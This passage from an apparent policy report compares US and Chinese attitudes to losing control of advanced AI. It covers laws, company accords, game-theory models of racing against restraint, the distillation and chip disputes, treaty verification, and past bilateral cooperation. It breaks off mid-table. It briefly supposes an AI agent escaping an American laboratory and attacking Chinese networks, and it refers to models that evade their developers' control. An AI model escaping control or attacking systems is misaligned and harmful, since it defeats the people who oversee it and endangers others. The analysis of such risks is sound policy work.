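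Voters give Congress a reason to act. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

### The states

California has the most direct binding rules on loss of control in either country. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation.

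Under SB 53, developers write their own safety plans, no official has to approve a model before release, and the largest fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing. But a company that breaks its published plan can end up in court, whereas China's guidance on loss of control is voluntary.

Federal officials are trying to limit what the states can do. The law firm Pillsbury reports that New York has also legislated on advanced models, but that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, but that law addresses discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophes, so the suit is only indirect evidence of how the administration would treat SB 53.

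### The companies

American developers have published fuller safety frameworks than Chinese developers have. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several leading companies also signed an accord with Trump at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies, and OpenAI's president signed too. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the audits. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", which bears directly on loss of control.

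Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. NPR reported that some signatories were already taking some of the steps in it. The accord is not much better evidence of fear than the pledges seventeen Chinese companies made in 2024.

OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, which is better evidence because delay costs money. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reports the halt and a split among the executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted leading companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted safety measures to catch up, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger.

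### Limits abroad

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's account of their talks describes no specific safety mechanism.

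Trump had already explained his reluctance in September, days after the two governments agreed on an incident channel. He said the United States was leading and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" This fits some Chinese observers' belief that Washington loses interest in guardrails when its lead is large. Xi's position also suits a country that is behind. Neither president has offered to cap his own country's models.

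### The two records side by side

| Question | United States | China | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the leader said about loss of control? | Trump wants a "kill switch" but expects AI to be easy to stop | Xi named loss of control as a risk in a speech in July 2026 | China |
| What does the law require? | No federal duty to test; California requires published safety plans and incident reports | Binding rules on content, but no compulsory test for loss of control | United States, because of California |
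| What can the official testing body do? | CAISSI has a small budget, no permanent head and no power to block a release | CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad; state institutes run voluntary tests | Neither |
| What have leading developers committed to? | Public safety frameworks and a voluntary accord | Voluntary pledges, with few published test results | United States |
| What limits would the government accept abroad? | Trump rejects global rules | Xi favours shared rules, but Beijing rejects a slowdown | China, in words only |

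China therefore does better on government statements, while the United States does better on state legal requirements and company publications. If "the United States" means only the administration, it loses its advantage on law.

### How the comparison can mislead

American dissent is public, while Chinese officials mostly disagree in private, so counting public statements can understate concern in China. To use an invented figure, suppose that 5% of legislators in each country are seriously worried about loss of control. That would be about 27 of the 535 members of Congress and about 150 of the nearly 3,000 deputies in China's legislature. If every worried American spoke up and every worried Chinese deputy kept quiet, the count would be 27 for the United States and zero for China, even though China had more than five times as many worried legislators.

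A single statement also carries different weight in the two countries. Senior officials clear a Chinese policy document before it appears, so even one sentence about human control has passed some review, though this doesn't make the document binding. A U.S. senator's speech may commit only the senator. The fair comparison for a State Council document is an executive order, while Sanders's bill is closer to a proposal by Chinese legal scholars.

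American vocabulary now causes some of the same confusion as *anquan*. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order in September requiring his agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks says he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but he may have meant AI of any kind. In June he told national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A Chinese analyst who took this as proof that Washington fears rogue AI would be making the same mistake that Western readers made with the Third Plenum decision.

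The result also depends on the date of the comparison. At the end of 2023, the United States had a binding federal reporting duty and a new safety institute, and would have done better than China on most of the five questions. By February 2025 the reporting duty was gone, and Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. China's official language on human control has changed much less since 2021, though it has also required less of developers.

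### Which government is the weaker partner

The United States should have better information to share in incident warnings, because American companies disclose some failures and California requires them to report others. But the California reports go to the state government, which cannot make a treaty with China. The federal government would have to collect the information and decide to share it.

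Washington may be the weaker partner on shared testing methods, even though Americans probably know more about testing. The NSA's work is classified and concerns hacking, so it is about the hardest kind to share with a rival. The civilian center could share more easily, but it has little money and uncertain leadership. CnAISDA also has serious weaknesses, so whichever side is better run would still lack a strong partner.

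Washington is clearly less willing than Beijing to accept verified limits at present. Its promises would also be fragile. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a later president could withdraw from a less formal agreement, just as Trump cancelled Biden's order. Beijing would probably find it easier to stay with one policy but harder to let foreigners check its compliance. Xi also risks little by making his offer while Trump refuses global rules, because nobody is asking Beijing to keep it.

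Sceptics are right that Beijing puts development ahead of safety. But Trump does the same, and says so more bluntly, so this alone can't show that China is the worse partner. Sceptics need evidence specific to China, such as a record of broken agreements or a refusal of inspections that Washington would accept.

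## Test whether fear on both sides is enough for cooperation

Even if leaders in Beijing and Washington both fear losing control of advanced AI and would give something up to prevent it, they may not cooperate, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, helps show what the two governments need besides fear.

### A game with two players

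Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, and neither sees the other's choice first. The table shows invented payoffs for one of them. Each government wants the highest average payoff.

| Its own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, without fear of losing control | 5 | 1 |
| Race, with that fear | 3 | 1 |

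Without fear, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would have gotten 4 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

Fear makes winning less attractive, since the winner may lose control of what it has built. Racing alone is now worth 3, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so restraint is better if the other side restrains, though racing is still better if the other side races. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above one half.

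Two sincerely frightened governments can therefore still race. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hold back, racing has an expected value of 1.8 and restraint 1.6.

Verification can give early warning of cheating, so that a government that restrains alone loses less. Suppose it gets 0.5 instead of 0. The expected payoff from restraint is then 4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 3.5*p*, which exceeds 1 + 2*p* when *p* is above one third. The same two governments, still putting *p* at 40%, would now both restrain, although neither has become more frightened or more trusting.

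The threshold depends on how much a side loses from each of two mistakes. In the game with fear, restraining while the other side races lowers its payoff by 1, as does racing while the other side restrains. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or one half. Fear lowers the threshold by increasing the second loss, and verification lowers it by reducing the first.

The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that cooperation on AI requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The game partly supports this. Self-interest can remove the reason to cheat a partner who shows restraint, but each side still needs some confidence in the other's restraint, or a way to check it. Trump's dismissal of Chinese controls suggests that this confidence is low, as does Chinese suspicion of American motives.

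### How fear can speed up a race

In this game, each government fears its own AI systems, but a real government may fear only its rival's. A president who trusts American engineers but not Chinese ones still values winning at 5 and rates a Chinese victory far below 0. Racing is then better for him whatever China does, and the more he fears AI in Chinese hands, the more he loses if he alone holds back. Even if he has some doubts about his own engineers and values winning at 3, a payoff of −2 for restraining alone raises the threshold for restraint from one half to three quarters.

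The heads of American AI companies show that people can fear AI and still race to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects some of their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Each may prefer that everyone stop but see no benefit in stopping alone.

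Governments also fear that whoever wins the AI race will dominate them. Rendall and colleagues warn that this fear could set off a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. AI makes the problem worse because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that governments worried about American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up. Military leaders who hear that superintelligence could overpower humanity may also conclude that it could overpower their enemies.

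Campaigners who try to bring the two governments together by frightening them about uncontrollable AI could have the opposite effect. A warning helps if it convinces leaders that nobody, including them, can yet control such a system. If they conclude only that the system would be powerful, the same warning could make them hurry to build it. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, and they urge Washington not to provoke it into a race.

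### What the game omits

The real contest has more than two players. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US–China halt that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Extra players also make agreement harder to sustain. If restraint is worthwhile only when three others also show restraint, and each independently does so with a probability of 80%, the chance that all three do is 51%. Adding a fourth lowers the chance to 41%, below the threshold of one half.

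Governments also don't fully control the companies that develop AI. The Center for American Progress describes two simultaneous races, one among laboratories within each country and one between American and Chinese laboratories. A president could sincerely choose restraint and still fail to get his own country's companies to comply.

The two sides also have unequal positions in the race. Suppose the leader expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if both race, while the follower expects only 0.5. Even if they are equally afraid, the leader then needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back, while the follower needs to be only one-third sure. Their positions could explain much of the difference between Xi's and Trump's stances in November, so Xi's offer to coordinate is weaker evidence of Chinese fear than it looks.

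The two governments may also disagree about how near the danger is. A government that expects trouble in twenty years may value winning at 5 today. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) argues that full treaties are premature because the two countries can't yet agree on AI's most serious risks. But he thinks they can cooperate without consensus or trust, and that doing nothing would be worse.

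The game is too pessimistic because it leaves out the fact that governments choose repeatedly. Each can respond to the other's cheating by racing too, which gives both a reason to cooperate. They can also learn about each other from their conduct on climate, health and narcotics. Repetition helps as long as no single round is decisive, but many people in both capitals fear that superintelligence would decide the outcome in one round.

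### The distillation dispute

Two disputes in 2026 tested how much distrust there can be before cooperation fails. One was about distillation, the training of an AI model on a stronger model's answers.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and to the use of "transfer stations", grey-market middlemen who hide where requests come from. They think the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not accuse Beijing of ordering the copying.

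Z.AI is the international name of Zhipu. Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist have signed IDAIS statements, and so has a co-founder of StepFun. These signatories could fear loss of control and still want to catch up cheaply, so the accusation is weak evidence of whether they signed sincerely. But it gives American companies a reason not to share anything useful with Zhipu or StepFun.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry complained of "smears" but said the two AI powers should cooperate more (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

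Officials had already discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The same official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

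This disagreement affects the payoffs in the game. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have no newer model to copy. The United States would then lose less by pausing alone than opponents of a pause usually assume. It would lose more if the two people close to Chinese developers are right. American officials can't consistently say both that China depends on copying and that it would race ahead if America stopped.

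### Chip controls before the November summit

The other quarrel was about the chips that train AI models. The US government had relaxed its export controls slightly in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The new rule covers overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been using to train models on chips they couldn't import (The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026)). Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for advanced chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Beijing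 called the rule economic coercion that ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026)).

The meeting went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The chip dispute remained unresolved, but Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

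### Which grades the disputes block

| Grade | Distillation | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Not blocked, since the leaders met later that month | Not blocked, since the leaders met three days later |
| Incident warnings | Not blocked, since the two sides agreed on a channel within three weeks | No sign of an effect |
| Shared testing methods | Probably a serious obstacle | Probably a minor obstacle |
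| Verified limits | A serious obstacle | A serious obstacle, though chip tracking could also help |

The evidence on the two lower grades is fairly good. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the agreement on warnings less than three weeks after the accusation. The two sides might have agreed on more without the quarrel, but nobody can observe that. The entries for the two higher grades are inferred, because neither government has seriously tried them.

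The distillation dispute hurts shared testing most because testing a model and copying it can look alike. Both involve sending it many difficult questions and saving the answers. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, so a Chinese laboratory that tested an American model through an ordinary account might get misleading results. Reuters also reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). An American official could therefore reasonably doubt that a method given to a civilian institute would stay there. The two sides could still exchange test designs and results without opening their models to each other.

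Chip controls can both help and hinder verified limits on training. Verifying any limit would probably require knowing where the advanced chips are, and export licences help with that. But the United States designed its controls to keep China behind, so Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that American inspectors were counting chips for the next round of restrictions.

### Confidence-building measures

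The political scientist Erica Lonergan recommends low expectations for the dialogue and warning channel agreed in September. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), she treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk that an accident escalates. She argues that they are not arms control, because they don't restrain either side's AI development or change the balance between the two, and nobody verifies or enforces them.

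For Lonergan's argument, it is enough that both governments worry about misreading each other in a crisis, especially where AI may affect decisions about nuclear weapons. They don't also have to fear uncontrollable AI. China listed strategic miscalculation and escalation among the risks in a 2021 position paper on military AI. Lonergan also notes that China thinks about AI risk in terms of regime and Party security, a concern the United States doesn't share.

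Some Chinese scholars prefer the same approach. Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) says sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and recommends small practical steps modelled on Cold War hotlines. In a separate article, CISS says the most promising place to start is cooperation against misuse by non-state actors, including measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

Sceptics can answer that joining a dialogue requires no sacrifice, so a government that intends to race will happily join, and its attendance is almost no evidence that it will cooperate. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank that favours measures to reduce distrust, conceded that the Cold War is an imperfect precedent because the competition between today's rivals has a different character. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, says that any such measures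 on AI will require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, which makes distrust an obstacle to the measures meant to reduce it.

The sceptics are right that joining a warning line proves little about a country's intentions, but the line could still be useful. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and attacks Chinese networks, a phone call could stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war, provided Beijing believes the caller. Even enemies would benefit from that, though it wouldn't affect the AI race itself.

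### Promises not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest address the fear of domination by asking how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. If Beijing believed this, losing the race would look less terrible, and China's payoff in the game for holding back alone would rise.

They consider two kinds of assurance. *Costly signals* are acts that would hurt a government if it were aggressive, such as a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. *Foreclosure guarantees* would make aggression difficult or impossible. The measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Their most ambitious ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

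They acknowledge the difficulties. Breaking a promise may have serious consequences for a country today but few once it has become overwhelmingly powerful, which they call the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

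Other sceptics go further. Patell and Guest quote an essay in which Hendrycks and Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The other side can also misread signals. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation he helped organize, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation is limited evidence, but the misreading happened even though the participants were trying to communicate.

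Patell and Guest reply that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. China's leaders can't be sure that AI would give anyone such dominance, or that America would get it first or abuse it. A modest signal might be enough to keep them from extreme measures such as a preventive attack. That is plausible, but it is easier to persuade a rival not to attack than to stop competing.

### A treaty with inspectors

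The most demanding proposal comes from Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits concern the number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the treaty would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, used about four times that many.
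- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, they could train freely.

To check this, the coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

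Good verification could do more than the earlier game suggests. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms. A government that restrains alone then has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Without fear of losing control, the value of racing alone also falls, from 5 to an even chance of 5 or 1, which averages 3. The threshold is again one third, so two governments with no fear of AI could cooperate if they had decent inspections. With fear as well, the threshold falls to one fifth. Fear may still be the reason they admit the inspectors.

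Sceptics such as McGuire doubt that anyone could verify such limits. The strongest technical objection is that a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models every year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they want to restrict research. Distillation also weakens the limit by letting a small training run gain skills from a model trained with much more computing. In one Chinese project, researchers improved an Alibaba model with only 10,750 examples derived from OpenAI's answers. But distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and under a halt there would be no new leading models to copy.

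The political objections are more serious. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty. Giving up that lead makes the offer more attractive to Beijing than to Washington. Nuclear arms control, the usual model, has also weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a successor. It describes a return to treaties of that kind as unlikely, but agreements on AI in nuclear matters as more achievable.

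The history of nuclear testing suggests that verification shapes what rivals can agree on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many inspections a year to allow on each other's territory under a complete test ban. They never settled on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but underground tests continued.

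An AI agreement could follow the same course and cover only what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres. That would leave gaps, but Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against designing verification around the worst case. He also stresses how much trouble definitions cause, and AI negotiators would have many to settle, starting with what counts as a training run. He advises doing the technical work before the politics are favourable and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Such an exchange would require little trust and could test McGuire's claim that nobody can check compliance with limits on AI.

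## Compare past US–China cooperation on shared threats

Washington and Beijing have often tried to cooperate against common dangers, and proponents of an AI agreement cite those efforts as proof that rivals can cooperate. Five cases have a long enough record to test that claim: climate change, fentanyl, epidemic disease, nuclear security and the ozone layer. For each, it helps to know whether both sides feared the same harm, whether either had to give up an advantage to cooperate, whether anyone could check compliance, whether the work survived a political crisis, and what it achieved.

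### Climate

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing. Obama promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, when about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources. The announcement made it easier for nearly 200 governments to reach the Paris Agreement a year later.

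Both governments then interrupted the work for political reasons. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks were convenient to suspend because they were unrelated to Taiwan.

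Fifteen months later, climate envoys Kerry and Xie formally repaired the damage with the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). Each country promised to advance at least five large carbon-capture projects by 2030 and to set methane targets for 2035, according to S&P Global's *US, China to collaborate on large-scale CCUS projects* (2023). But the IEA's *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2024) shows that on methane, each side mainly agreed to carry out its own national plan. Li notes in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* that the text came out a day before Biden met Xi, after months of visits, so it was partly a result of improving relations.

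By 2024, US emissions were about 20% below their 2005 level, well short of Obama's target. China got almost 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources, nearly meeting its 2030 target six years early, but its carbon dioxide emissions had grown by roughly a fifth since 2014. It is hard to say how much of this record is due to cooperation. Smog and a huge solar industry gave Beijing its own reasons to build clean power. In September 2025, after Trump had ordered the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, Xi announced China's first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7–10% below their peak by 2035.

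### Fentanyl

Beijing cut off counternarcotics work over the same Taiwan visit, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *China and US start working group to combat flood of fentanyl*. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, has killed very many Americans but few people in China, so the two governments never feared the same harm.

China's first big step came on 1 May 2019, when it controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class, as Washington had asked. It defined the class by chemical structure so that makers could not escape the rule by slightly altering the molecule. In *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Liu (2026) explains that the main risk from China then shifted from finished fentanyl to precursors, the chemicals from which Mexican cartels make the drug. Because the trade had moved, American deaths involving synthetic opioids still rose, roughly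 doubling between 2019 and 2022.

Cooperation resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Washington lifted sanctions on a Chinese government forensics laboratory in return for action against the drug trade. A joint working group, which the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024) calls "a critical mechanism", started on 30 January 2024. China then placed 46 more psychoactive substances under control and tightened its rules on seven chemicals, according to *Partners needed in war against drugs* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a state newspaper.

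Zhang complains that the 20% tariff Trump imposed over fentanyl in early 2025 disrupted this "fragile framework", but the work continued. Liu records that China controlled two more precursors that July, and in November it began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to North America. It added three more in May 2026, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing. DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026) reports that officials from both countries had also met in Colorado that February. Beijing seems to treat drug control as something it can trade, and that has sustained cooperation better than sympathy might have.

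American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and a provisional 37,393 in 2025, a drop of nearly half in two years. Liu warns against treating China's role in this as settled, because treatment, the overdose antidote naloxone and changes in the cartels may all have helped. She takes seriously a 2026 article in *Science* that argues that there was a shock to the fentanyl supply, possibly linked to Chinese controls. But the timing fits that link poorly, because the shock apparently began in mid- or late 2023 and the seven chemical controls took effect only in September 2024.

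Compliance is also hard to check. Anyone can read China's list of controlled chemicals, but outsiders rarely learn whether the government refuses licences or prosecutes sellers. One exception came in November 2024, when American prosecutors said China's police ministry had told them that people had been arrested at Hubei Aoks, a chemical company the prosecutors had just indicted, and that the company had been dissolved.

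### Disease

SARS, a coronavirus disease that emerged in southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 people worldwide, gave the United States and China good reason to fear the same threat. Chinese officials hid its extent for months. Beijing dismissed its health minister in April 2003 and later built a national system for reporting infections. In 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations, which now require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. That year the United States and China started a joint programme on emerging diseases.

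US–China cooperation on infectious disease worked well in 2013. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in China, Chinese scientists shared its genetic sequence on the day China reported the first cases, and American researchers used it to start work on a vaccine. A year later both countries sent medical teams to West Africa to fight Ebola.

US–China health cooperation had weakened before COVID-19. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US disease-control agency had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 since January 2017. Local officials in Wuhan discouraged doctors from talking about the new illness. The WHO first learned of it on 31 December 2019 from a notice published by Wuhan's health commission, not through a formal Chinese notification. A Shanghai laboratory had the virus's sequence by 5 January but published it only on 11 January, without official permission. The authorities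 closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

Relations then broke down as each government blamed the other. Trump moved to leave the WHO, and in 2021 Beijing rejected the organization's plan for a second study of the virus's origin. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in its first two years, but nobody knows how many of them an earlier warning would have prevented.

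This is the closest precedent for AI incident warnings, and it is discouraging. China's leaders didn't want an epidemic and had accepted a duty to report one, but the people who saw it first were afraid of being blamed. An engineer whose model escapes, or the official who oversees him, could have the same fear in either country.

### Nuclear security

The most detailed account of the nuclear case is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In July 1994 the US State Department approved contacts between American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and that October Hecker visited China's main weapons institute. He writes that he learned only later that the institute had conducted a nuclear test that same week. His hosts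 wanted to work together on basic science and warhead safety, but Washington limited the programme mostly to methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme's high point was a week-long demonstration of these methods near Beijing in June 1998.

The exchange ended the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. The Cox Report also alleged, in a passage that the USC US-China Institute reproduces, that Chinese visits to the laboratories made it easier to target American weapons scientists. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. A government panel found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, but urged Washington not to end scientific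 contacts. Washington ignored that advice, according to Hecker, and the Chinese government responded to the Cox Report by cutting off all contact with the American laboratories for several years.

Around 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that past cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories had been legal and mutually beneficial. The attempt to revive that cooperation failed because American officials could agree to call it legal but not beneficial.

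Cooperation through civilian institutes went better. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as mainly a foreign problem, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two sides improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material totalling 7 million curies, and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 other sites. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016.

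Hecker believes all this greatly improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, but he helped design the programme, so his judgement calls for some caution. He writes that the Americans aren't sure how much of it China's weapons complex adopted. Official cooperation has since almost disappeared. Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, doubts that the two governments could easily build such a centre together today. NTI still held unofficial talks there in July 2026, and it blames strategic competition for derailing the official ones.

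### The ozone layer

The proponents' strongest example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though it is a global agreement rather than a US–China one. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help developing ones pay for substitutes. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts this aid at $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries so far. China's government says it has eliminated about 628,000 tonnes of these chemicals, more than half of the developing world's total (Xinhua, *China makes significant contribution to ozone layer recovery*, 2025).

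The treaty also survived serious cheating. Countries had reported an end to production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. A few years later scientists noticed that its concentration was falling too slowly. Stations in South Korea and Japan sampled polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace much of the excess to two Chinese provinces, Shandong and Hebei. NOAA (2021), the US atmospheric agency, gives eastern China's emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

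| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the excess | 7.2 |
| 2014–2017, at the height of it | 15 |
| 2019, after scientists published their findings | 5 |

A scientist not involved in the studies told Science News that "China clearly took action". But Stephen Montzka, who led the global analysis, said "we got lucky this time", because monitoring stations happened to be in the right place.

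The rule for a related gas, HFC-23, is looser. This by-product of making refrigerant does little harm to the ozone layer but warms the climate about 14,800 times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to work on phasing down HFCs, the family of gases it belongs to. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) said the phase-down could avoid some 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. A 2016 amendment to the Protocol requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable".

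*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference warms the climate about as much as 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. North-western Europe also emitted several times what it reported, though the amounts were tiny by comparison. Worldwide, reported and measured emissions had agreed for two decades until 2014, while a United Nations scheme supported and verified the destruction of the gas, mostly in China. The cause of the gap since then is uncertain. The head of the treaty's secretariat told Inside Climate News (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*) that the secretariat takes countries' figures for destroyed HFC-23 at face value and that nobody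 is investigating a breach.

### The five records side by side

| Case | Same fear? | Cost to either side's position | Could anyone check? | In a political crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
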